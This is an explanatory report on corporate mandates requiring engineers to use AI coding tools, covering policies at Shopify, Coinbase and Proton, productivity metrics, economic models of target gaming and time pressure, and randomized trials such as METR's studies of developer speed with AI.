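# AI coding mandates and delivery pressure: effects on software quality, engineers' autonomy and product outcomes

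## What companies require and how software work is measured

An AI coding mandate is an instruction from a company's leadership that its software engineers use artificial intelligence in their work. It can range from a stated expectation to a threat of dismissal, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "mandate" for that whole range. Mandates spread through technology companies from 2025 onwards. They often come with pressure to ship more features in less time, because executives expect the tools to pay for themselves through higher output. Critics fear that the combination produces worse code, takes away engineers' control over how they work and fills products with features that no customer wanted. Defenders reply that people rarely learn a demanding new tool until someone pushes them. Judging the dispute requires knowing how software is made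 and what companies measure in the process.

### The path of one code change

Suppose a shop owner who sells through an online platform asks to see refunds in the buyer's currency. Someone at the platform company writes the request down, and a manager approves it. An engineer makes a private copy of the company's shared code, edits it and saves the changes in timestamped steps called commits. If the engineer uses an AI tool, the tool also logs the lines it suggested, the lines the engineer accepted and the tokens it used. Tokens are the units of text, often fragments of words, that vendors use to measure and bill AI use.

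When the change looks ready, the engineer opens a pull request, which packages the edits for checking before they join the shared code. After automated tests run, the change goes to code review, where another engineer or, increasingly, an automated reviewer reads it, comments on it, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The engineer then merges it into the shared code. Throughput is the number of pull requests per engineer in a given period, and companies can get it directly from their code-hosting service. The same records show how long each pull request took. A study by He and colleagues of 802 developers at one company used two such measures. Total cycle time runs from the first commit until someone merges or closes the request, and review lead runs from the first human review to the same end point. The distinction between human and automated reviews matters because bots produced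 about 38% of the review entries in that company's records.

The shop owner still sees no difference, because new code reaches customers only when the company deploys it to the live service. Companies measure deployment mainly by how often it happens and how long a commit takes to reach the live service. If the refund page then shows wrong amounts, the engineer may revert the change, by submitting another that undoes it, or rush out a fix. A failure that needs an urgent response is called an incident, and companies record how often incidents happen and how long recovery takes.

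Researchers use reverts as a rough sign of defects because they are easy to count. But a bug fixed three weeks later in an ordinary pull request doesn't produce a revert. Neither does technical debt, the future maintenance cost of code that works now but will be hard to change safely. Revert counts also don't measure whether people use a feature, for example whether shop owners look at a refund page.

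AI coding tools have come in three generations. Autocomplete, the original form of GitHub Copilot, suggests the next few lines as the engineer types, so the engineer reads each suggestion as it appears. An interactive agent, such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code, takes an instruction in plain language and edits several files while the engineer watches and corrects it. An autonomous agent completes a whole task alone and hands back a finished pull request, so the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. Writing a pull request by hand takes hours, which used to limit how many reviewers received.

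### Four forms of mandate

Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online shops, gave the best-known example of a stated expectation. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent staff a memo on 20 March 2025 and posted it publicly in April, saying that someone was already leaking it. He wrote that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", including himself. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work, as Fortune (2025) reported, and questions about AI use were added to performance and peer reviews. Lütke set no target for usage, but a question in a performance review is more than encouragement. By June 2025 Shopify also had a leaderboard of its heaviest token users. It later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" so that staff would not compete to top it, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software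 engineers.

A usage target sets how much employees must use AI. The best-documented case comes from outside software engineering. On 31 March 2025, a large medical-device company in China ordered its roughly 5,000 employees outside production to send at least 200 queries a month to an in-house chat assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full log of those queries. Employees who missed the quota once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Headquarters halved the quota in July after staff complained that it took up their time.

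The evidence about engineers is more anecdotal. In April 2026, a Salesforce engineer told Gergely about a desktop widget that showed each person's AI spending beside an expected minimum, which was then $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Engineers call running up AI use for its own sake "tokenmaxxing". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon was warning staff against the practice by October 2026, even though it had a usage target of its own.

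An output target sets how much engineers must deliver. For example, in June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineering staff to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months.

Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, fired engineers who missed a deadline to set up AI coding tools without a good reason, according to its chief executive, Brian Armstrong. He gave the account on a podcast, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported it that August in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*. The company had bought Copilot and Cursor licences, and Armstrong heard that getting every engineer started might take quarters. He gave them until the end of the week to set the tools up, though they did not yet have to use them every day, and called those who missed the deadline to a Saturday meeting.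 Some had a good reason, such as a trip, and the others, he said, "got fired". He did not say how many people lost their jobs, and Coinbase did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so the episode rests on his word. He also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of that quarter, up from about a third. In May 2026 Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, and Armstrong described the company he was rebuilding as "an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it" (Fortune, 2026).

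Employers can also tie jobs to AI use without dismissing anyone. Proton, the Swiss encrypted email provider, planned to re-interview its staff, starting on 4 November 2026, about their AI use. *Proton CEO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises press reports that the results might decide who stayed, as well as the company's denial that it planned layoffs. Chief executive Andy Yen dropped the plan on 30 October, after an investigation by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *Proton’s CEO Cancels AI ‘Re-Interviews’*).

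The executives gave reasons, some better than others. Lütke had earlier invited staff to "tinker" with AI, and BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job* quotes him as saying that this was "too much of a suggestion". He argued that prompting is a skill and that many people give up after one poor answer. He added that in a company growing 20–40% a year, everyone must improve by at least that much. The growth argument is weak, since a company can serve more customers with the same software, or hire. The learning argument is stronger, and it has some support from the medical-device company, where only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in the month before the order and another 31.2% used it for the first time in the month after. Armstrong mostly stressed urgency. Staffing is also a factor. Shopify's rule makes AI the alternative to a new hire, and Yen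 has said that 2026 will be the last year in which Proton hires engineers.

### What the numbers stand for

Managers have long wanted a single measure of an engineer's productivity, but researchers have long said that none exists. The 2021 SPACE framework lists five dimensions that companies should consider together: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Activity covers anything that can be counted, such as commits, pull requests and completed reviews. Performance covers outcomes, such as whether the code works reliably and whether customers adopt it. The framework rules out rewarding or penalising engineers on activity alone, because a rise in pull requests may reflect better tools or longer working hours.

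DORA, a research programme now at Google, measures a team's delivery process rather than individual engineers. Its five metrics fall into two groups, which Harvey defines in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* as follows.

| Group | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Change lead time | Time from commit to running in production |
| Throughput | Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them |
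| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention |
| Instability | Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to an incident |

DORA uses "throughput" to describe changes that reach users, while most studies of AI coding use it to mean pull requests per engineer. He et al. equate their cycle time with DORA's lead time, but theirs ends when code is merged. A company that merged code twice as fast but released it no sooner would therefore improve its cycle time but perhaps not its lead time.

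Harvey reports that speed and stability go together in DORA's research, with the best teams doing well on all five metrics and the worst doing poorly on all five. Defenders of fast delivery can fairly cite this correlation across teams, but it doesn't show what happens when a boss orders a team to speed up. Harvey warns that telling every application team to deploy several times a day by the end of the year makes teams more likely to game the number. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same concern applies to an order to double merged pull requests.

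The refund page shows that activity, quality, developer experience and product value can vary separately. The engineer could split the work into four pull requests and quadruple the measured activity without changing anything else. The code could ship without a revert and still be hard to understand and change. The engineer could have enjoyed the job or spent a miserable afternoon correcting an agent's guesses. People might not use the page even if it worked perfectly.

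*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023 and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts, of which a typical study used about five. Studies of productivity mostly measured time and output and rarely looked at well-being. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 and found that most organisations had no objective metrics for productivity or quality. Without such metrics, a company that requires its engineers to use AI cannot measure how the requirement affects either.

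### Three claims and the studies that could test them

Arguments about mandates often conflate three claims: that AI coding tools raise output, that they lower quality, and that compulsion or pressure does separate harm. All three could be true, or only one. If a company's code gets worse after a mandate, the tools may be the cause, and the same engineers might have written the same code had they chosen the tools freely. Isolating the harm of compulsion requires comparing people who use similar tools under different degrees of pressure, which is by far the rarest kind of evidence.

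A randomized experiment is the cleanest way to test claims about the tools. Researchers randomly choose which engineers or tasks get AI, so the two groups are similar on average in skill, motivation and difficulty of work. A difference in results too large to be chance must then come from the tool. Many of these experiments are less realistic than everyday work because they use short, self-contained tasks and willing participants. They also tend to randomize access to a tool, whereas a mandate removes the choice not to use it. Companies do not randomly select which teams face dismissal, so these experiments do not reproduce that pressure either.

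Without random assignment, comparisons are subject to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. He and colleagues found a large one at the company they studied, where early adopters already had throughput nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers before they used the tools. A simple comparison of users with non-users there would have attributed this existing difference to AI.

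A within-person comparison addresses part of this problem by comparing each engineer's output before and after adopting AI. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people but not of changes over time, so a reorganisation or busy season in the same months would look like an effect of AI.

Difference-in-differences removes the shared part of those changes. Suppose engineers who adopt a tool go from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while colleagues who do not adopt it go from 8 to 10 over the same months. The adopters gained 4, but 2 of those seem to reflect a change that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of the tool is (14 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 2 pull requests a month. The method assumes that, without the tool, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the others. No data can fully prove this, but researchers check whether the two groups had parallel trends in the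 months before adoption.

The same method can test the effect of compulsion if a company tightens or loosens a mandate in some places and not in others. This happened by accident at the medical-device company, where headquarters announced the lower quota in an informal memo that some branches took as binding while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen branches switched to 100 queries immediately, and 15 were still enforcing 200 in December 2025. Gong and colleagues compared employees in the two groups and found that the lower quota reduced usage by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%, with repeated and off-task queries making up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. This is direct evidence that a heavier target can itself do harm, but it comes from salespeople using a chat assistant, and whether it applies to engineers is a guess. The study by He and colleagues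 could not run such a test because the company's output target took effect for everyone on one date, so its effect could not be separated from that of anything else that changed that month. The study estimated only the effect of adopting AI.

All of these designs measure a tool as it was on certain dates, and most of the measurements predate the models in use in December 2026. Tools can also change a lot during a single study. He and colleagues analysed a company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time the company moved from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic released three new leading models, and the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-created rose from near zero to about 90%. "Using AI" therefore meant something different at the company in early 2025 than in spring 2026, and the company's logs do not show which model a developer was using.

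## Why a mandate could help or harm: the theory

Most of the theory depends on how much time AI tools save, and executives usually set a target before anyone knows that. For example, an engineer who works 40 hours a week and spends two hours writing and one hour checking each change finishes about 13.3 changes a week (40 ÷ 3). If her company tells her to use AI to double that to 26.7, she has 1.5 hours to write and check each change.

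If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, she can meet the target and still spend an hour checking each change. If AI cuts the writing only to one hour, which is still a big improvement, she has half an hour left to check each change, half as much as before. She could keep the full hour of checking by working longer, but 26.7 changes would then take about 53 hours. Or she could do 20 changes properly in her 40 hours, then either miss the target or split a third of the changes in two to bring the count to 26.7. Whether the order does harm therefore depends on how much AI speeds up the writing.

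Checking also limits the gain, which economists call a weak-link problem. Even if writing took no time, an hour of checking per change would hold her to 40 changes a week, three times her old output. She may also need longer to check code that she didn't write. If checking took an hour and a quarter, she would have to cut writing to 15 minutes to double her output. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, argues that code review is the bottleneck when AI speeds up writing, and that the size of the gain depends on how abstract the task is, how mature the codebase is and how experienced the engineer is. Farrag's review of 67 sources relies partly on industry reports, and no one independently checked the selection. But the point about variation doesn't depend on precise numbers. A single company-wide target may be easy for someone starting a new service and out of reach for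 a colleague repairing old code.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

When time runs short something has to give, and economists have a reason to expect that it will be the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides attention between two tasks. The employer can measure one of them, such as the number of changes, but not the other, such as the care taken over each. The argument has four premises:

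- The worker minds the total amount of work but not the split between the tasks.
- Up to some number of hours, the worker is content to work for a flat wage.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so output produced with no care is worth nothing.
- Pay rises with measured output at some rate, α, which the employer chooses.

If α is zero, the worker puts in the usual hours and, having no preference about how to split them, follows the employer's wishes. If α is even slightly above zero, the worker can earn more without extra effort by moving hours from care to the countable task. The worker therefore moves all of them, and the product becomes worthless. The best α is zero, even if the employer can measure the countable task perfectly.

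Real jobs are less stark, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a softer rule. Leaving risk aside, and in simpler notation than theirs, the best reward for an extra hour of measured work is

α = M − s × U

Here M is what an extra hour of measured work is worth to the employer, U is what an extra hour of unmeasured work is worth, and s is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If s is zero, the employer should reward measured work at its full value, M. The reward should fall as s rises. If measured and unmeasured work help each other, s is negative and the reward should exceed M.

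AI can change s. If the tool cuts the engineer's writing time to half an hour per change, she can double her output without displacing any checking, so s is close to zero and the target does no damage. If it cuts her writing time only to an hour, every change beyond the twentieth takes time from checking. The model therefore predicts harm only where meeting the target takes time from work that nobody measures.

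Holmstrom and Milgrom supported the idea with the example of building contracts. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include incentives to finish on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial construction often do. They explain this by noting that commercial building is more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor its quality. By the same logic, a target for merged pull requests should do less damage in a company with thorough automated tests than in one that depends on colleagues reading the code carefully. The remedy they derived is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A software company could exempt its main reviewers from the target.

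The model concerns pay, but mandates mostly work through performance reviews and fear of dismissal. Its reasoning still applies if an engineer's career depends on the number. If a target applies only to the company's average and nobody's career depends on it, engineers have much less reason to distort anything.

Goodhart's law, which Harvey raised against deployment targets, holds that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in the 1970s about the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to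 get one.

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, retell the classic illustration of gaming a target, a Soviet cartoon in which a factory meets a target set in tons by making one enormous nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it. Likewise, an engineer who splits one change into two pull requests produces real pull requests and breaks no rule. Hood and Piotrowska also explain that once people gain from reporting a higher figure, a comparison of before and after mixes the true change with the change in reporting.

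People often treat the two arguments as one, but either effect can occur without the other. Splitting pull requests makes the count useless as a measure, but it may not harm the software, since colleagues may find small changes easier to review. If an engineer halves the checking, the software suffers but the count stays accurate, because the engineer did finish 26.7 changes. Evidence that engineers game a number is therefore not enough to show that quality has fallen.

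### Deadlines and shortcuts

Many engineers care about quality whether or not anyone measures it. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, presents a model centred on such engineers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his cases. A team installing software in a new manufacturing plant was running late and took a shortcut. They knew that it would eventually crash the system and that by then their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

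*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models time pressure as a game between two developers with the same manager. Each developer's deadline is unrealistic with probability p. A developer with an unrealistic deadline either does the job properly and finishes late, or takes a hidden shortcut and finishes on time. A developer who finishes late loses C in career terms, but only if the colleague appears to be on time. Each developer loses Q if one of them takes a shortcut, and somewhat more than Q if both do, because poor software hurts the whole company's reputation. C is larger than either of these quality losses.

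Suppose the colleague always does the job properly. A developer who does the same then loses C only when the colleague has a realistic deadline, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. A developer who takes a shortcut loses Q for certain. Doing the job properly is therefore at least as good when (1 − p) × C is no more than Q, which means p is at least 1 − Q/C. With C = 4 and Q = 2, the threshold is 0.5. Below the threshold, both developers take shortcuts whenever a deadline is unrealistic, so more pressure means more shortcuts. Above it, missed deadlines are so common that they carry little stigma. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines *more* aggressively.

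Even above the threshold, a developer benefits from good work only if the colleague does good work too. If the colleague always cuts corners, the developer who does good work is still the only one who looks late, so a team can keep cutting corners at any level of pressure.

Basten and colleagues ran the first tests of the model, with students. In an experiment with abstract choices and 48 participants, the share of unrealistic deadlines on which students chose quality rose from 24.6% when p was 0.4 to 78.7% when p was 0.9. In a second experiment, 124 students wrote simple web pages, and the share rose from 42.5% at the lowest level of pressure to 60.3% at the highest. Basten and colleagues interpreted the results as support for Austin's model, though with a higher threshold than he predicted. In their raw counts for the web-page experiment, however, students took shortcuts on 36% of all tasks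 at the highest level of pressure, against 26% at the lowest, because unrealistic deadlines were twice as common at the highest level.

The model predicts that an AI mandate is most dangerous when its target is unrealistic for some engineers but comfortable for most of their colleagues. This is likely to happen because AI speeds up some engineers' work more than others'. An engineer repairing old code, for example, has to cut corners to avoid looking bad next to colleagues who meet the target. A stretch goal that nearly everyone misses without punishment would be safer.

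Software researchers studied deadline pressure for decades before AI tools existed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured outcomes in companies or experiments, seven found that pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped up to a point, and two found the opposite. Nine found lower quality and three did not, though two of those three had no statistical support. The review concluded that small to moderate pressure brings benefits, partly because people concentrate on the basic requirements, and that very high pressure adds nothing. In one of the experiments, 130 students testing software by hand found fewer defects under a time limit but more per hour. A study of 66 company projects found that tightening the budget shortened the work up to a point and lengthened it beyond that.

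The kind of task also matters. In another experiment, people who wrote database queries under a time limit worked no faster and got fewer right, and the researchers suspected that participants had no way to speed up. At one telecom company, researchers traced 40% of all defects to time pressure, but the share was 70% for defects in algorithms. AI gives engineers a way to write faster. If it doesn't also speed up checking, the pre-AI findings on quality should still apply to that part of the work.

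Nearly all the favourable results come from short experiments or single projects, and Kuutila and colleagues warn that exhaustion may take longer to appear. They cite a 19-month study of an internet start-up whose managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Decisions sped up and the company grew to $125 million, but growth seemed to require still faster decisions. The board began to ignore valid objections, and the company went bankrupt. The study covers one company in an unusual market, so it doesn't show how common this risk is.

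### Control over one's own work

Besides affecting engineers' time and incentives, a mandate could reduce their motivation. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people work willingly and well when a job meets their needs for autonomy (acting by choice), competence and connection with others. An order to use a tool takes away some of that autonomy, so it could reduce motivation even if the tool is excellent and saves hours.

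*Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025), a doctoral project with 200 experimental participants and 46 interviewees, applied the theory to programming with AI. Assigning professionals to programming roles that suited their personalities raised their intrinsic motivation by an average of 23%. Participants' sense of self-determination also depended heavily on whether the AI acted as an assistant, navigator or independent agent. These findings support the premise that how people work with AI affects their motivation. The project did not compare volunteers with people required to use AI, so applying its findings to mandates is an inference.

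The theory also suggests that the form of the mandate matters. A usage target dictates how engineers work, while an output target dictates their pace but lets them choose their methods. Kuutila and colleagues draw on an established model in occupational psychology in which heavy demands harm employees less when they have control over their work. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) includes a hypothesis, taken from research on other jobs, that workers under time pressure are more productive when they have more control. If so, the worst design sets both targets, because it raises demands and removes control.

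But autonomy is only one of the three needs. An engineer whose employer makes her learn a tool may become more competent and come to endorse the rule, especially if her manager gave a good reason for it. The theory therefore predicts that an unexplained minimum for token use will cause more resentment than a requirement to try the tools that comes with training and an end date.

### Inertia, practice and the J-curve

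The argument for a mandate assumes that AI tools save much time only for people who are skilled with them, and that people gain this skill only by using the tools. Beginners may be slower with a tool than without it, so engineers bear the lost time now, while the benefit comes later and goes partly to the company. A sensible engineer with a deadline every week keeps putting off learning. If these assumptions hold, a mandate can help even engineers who resent it. This reasoning supports Lütke's complaint that an invitation to tinker was too weak.

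The premise about skill may not hold. The tools may become so easy to use that nobody needs a push, or change so quickly that what people learned under a mandate is soon out of date. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced Cursor with Claude Code within about a year, and nobody knows how much skill carried over.

The productivity J-curve extends the argument from people to organisations. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used the term for what happens when firms adopt a technology with many uses. Firms first spend heavily on new processes and training, which statistics count as cost but not as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises later, when the investment pays off. He and colleagues cite the precedent of computers bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only when firms also reorganised workflows, developed new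 skills and decentralised decisions, and a top-down mandate fits poorly with the last of these.

To illustrate the curve, suppose the 40-hour engineer spends eight hours a week for ten weeks learning the tool and building automated tests. During those weeks she finishes 10.7 changes a week instead of 13.3, or 26.7 fewer in all. If each change then takes two hours instead of three, she finishes 20 a week and makes up the loss in four weeks. A manager who judged the tool by her output in week ten would conclude that it had made her less productive.

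A high output target takes away those eight hours. Kuutila and colleagues describe a simulation, based on interviews, in which developers under pressure skip reviews, tests and documentation. The simulated company also spends too little time improving its tools and processes, and its capacity to produce software falls. According to He and colleagues, interview researchers call the AI version of this the "productivity pressure paradox". One possible remedy is to add buffer periods, with no assigned tasks, to the development cycle. Teams at a large software company kept to their schedules better after it did this. So the J-curve is a good argument for requiring people to learn while expecting less of them for a time, but not for demanding double output from the first month. A twelve-month deadline leaves room for the dip only if managers tolerate it.

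The J-curve also makes failure too easy to excuse, because an executive can call any bad quarter the bottom of the J. The claim becomes testable if the company states in advance how long it expects the dip to last and what it is investing in. A company that has trained nobody and changed no process has no reason to expect the upswing.

### Signs of gaming and signs of real gains

The engineer whose writing time falls only to an hour can reach 26.7 by splitting changes, checking less or working longer, while a colleague whose writing time falls to half an hour can reach it without doing any of these. Each route should show up differently in a company's records.

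| | Splitting changes | Checking less | Working longer | Real time savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Size of each change | Smaller | Same | Same | Same or larger |
| Review effort per changed line | Same | Lower | Same | Same |
| Defects per changed line | Same | Higher, often months later | Same at first, higher if people tire | Same |
| Working hours | Same | Same | Up | Same |

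The count of changes rises in every column, so a higher count could come from gaming or from real gains. The timing of the rise can help a little in telling them apart. Engineers can split their work into smaller changes without learning anything new, so a count inflated that way should jump soon after the mandate is announced. Gains from learning should build gradually, and faster for the engineers who use the tools most.

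Some of these signs can have other causes. Human review effort may fall because engineers are cutting corners or because an automated reviewer has taken over the routine part, and only later defects will show whether the automated review was good enough. Code changes may get larger because engineers take on bigger problems or because an agent writes more code than the problem needs. A short study will also miss the kind of defects that closed Austin's plant.

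Well-written, carefully checked features that customers don't want show none of these signs. Deciding what to build is also hard to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to it as much as to review.

If the tools themselves lower quality, code should suffer as much when engineers choose to use them as when they are required to. If pressure causes the harm, defects, working hours and resentment should rise as enforcement gets stricter. When a company removes a usage target, engineers who learned something valuable should keep using the tools, while use that existed only to meet the target should disappear, as much of it did when the Chinese medical-device company halved its quota.

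## Randomized experiments on speed and maintainability

Whether an engineer can meet a higher output target without checking less depends on how much time AI saves her. Randomized trials have measured this since 2022. The early trials found large time savings on small tasks. A 2025 trial on real work found that AI slowed developers down, and its follow-up had problems because many developers refused to work without AI.

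### Early trials

The best-known early result comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. They randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot and timed each programmer until the code passed twelve automated tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true savings that fits the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

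The conditions favoured Copilot. The task was small and self-contained, and AI models had probably been trained on many similar programs. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours, so both groups had a strong incentive to hurry. Nobody assessed the code beyond running the twelve tests. Peng and colleagues noted that Copilot could lower code quality if programmers were less attentive.

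Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, used a task closer to everyday work. In the summer of 2024 they asked 96 Google engineers to build a message-logging service, starting from ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The engineers randomly assigned to use Google's AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on developers' ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%. The study counted pull requests as tasks, so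 some of the increase could come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

Employees of companies that build AI tools took part in all three trials. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists no independent randomized trial before the one METR published in July 2025. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

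For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on it. Everyone therefore worked under both conditions, and because the list was fixed before the flip, nobody could look more productive by splitting tasks afterwards.

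On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. In both cases, they opened a pull request, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and reported their total time. They recorded their screens for most of the work, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

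They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast)

AI is 1 if the coin allowed the tools and 0 if it did not, and the forecast is the developer's prediction of the time needed without AI. A β of about 0.174 means that tasks took 1.19 times as long when AI was allowed. Including the forecast corrects for the fact that the AI tasks were, by chance, slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

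### Explanations and objections

The result surprised Becker and colleagues, and they checked 21 possible explanations against the recordings, surveys and subsets of the data. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. They warned that the trial was too small to establish any single explanation.

Three of the five supported explanations concern the projects and the developers. The developers knew their code extremely well, the code was large and old, and much of the important knowledge about it was never written down. AI slowed developers down more on tasks in which they rated themselves expert. It seemed to help with unfamiliar tasks. One developer estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature of Git, the version-control system, that he had never used before.

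The fourth factor is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI, then threw the result away and did it by hand.

The last factor is optimism. Developers could always leave AI switched off, so permission to use it would never have slowed down someone with perfect judgement. These developers believed that AI was helping, so they kept using it when it wasn't.

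Becker and colleagues ruled out several possible flaws in their method. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% from developers' own reports. Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower with AI. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed.

Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. They may have done more than the tasks required, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

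The effect of skill with AI tools is the hardest question to settle. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and results did not improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. A second later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours, and including his tasks cut the apparent gain for experienced users from about 25% to about zero. The trial therefore can't test the productivity J-curve, which predicts that benefits come only after long practice.

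One participant publicly raised further objections. This developer had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large open-ended projects also stayed out because they were harder to package as tasks, even though AI might have helped more there. The developer also admitted to drifting off to social media while the tool worked, and argued that models had improved so much since February 2025 that the result would soon be out of date. Other critics pointed out that hourly pay gave nobody a reason to hurry, but this applied equally to tasks with and without AI, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

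### Perceived and measured speed

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took about 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers predicted quite well which tasks would be long and which short, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

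Participants in the web-server trial underestimated Copilot's benefit, guessing that it made them 35% more productive when the measured saving was 55.8%. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later study of new Copilot users at a multinational company, in which 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. The company's usage records, which covered 51 people in a randomized trial, showed no statistically significant differences, but such a small sample could have missed real ones.

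Self-reports can therefore overstate or understate the speedup, and nobody knows in advance which. A manager who sets an output target from engineers' estimates of how much faster they have become could be relying on time savings that don't exist. Past errors in self-reports are also one reason METR (2026) doubted the size of the gains that respondents reported in its own survey.

### The follow-up and the refusal to work without AI

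In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with the same design. By then developers had newer agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February, along with its reasons for not trusting them. The trial had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones.

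| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early-2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new to the follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR was more worried that the trial had lost the people and tasks that AI helps most.

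First, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, so it saves her 23% overall. If she submits only the six, random assignment still gives a correct estimate of 5% for those tasks, but that is far below her saving across all ten.

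The trial also missed some developers entirely, as a growing share told METR that they would not do half their work without AI. If a colleague who finishes every task in half the time with AI declines to join, the true average time saving for the two of them is 36.5%, but the trial still measures 5%.

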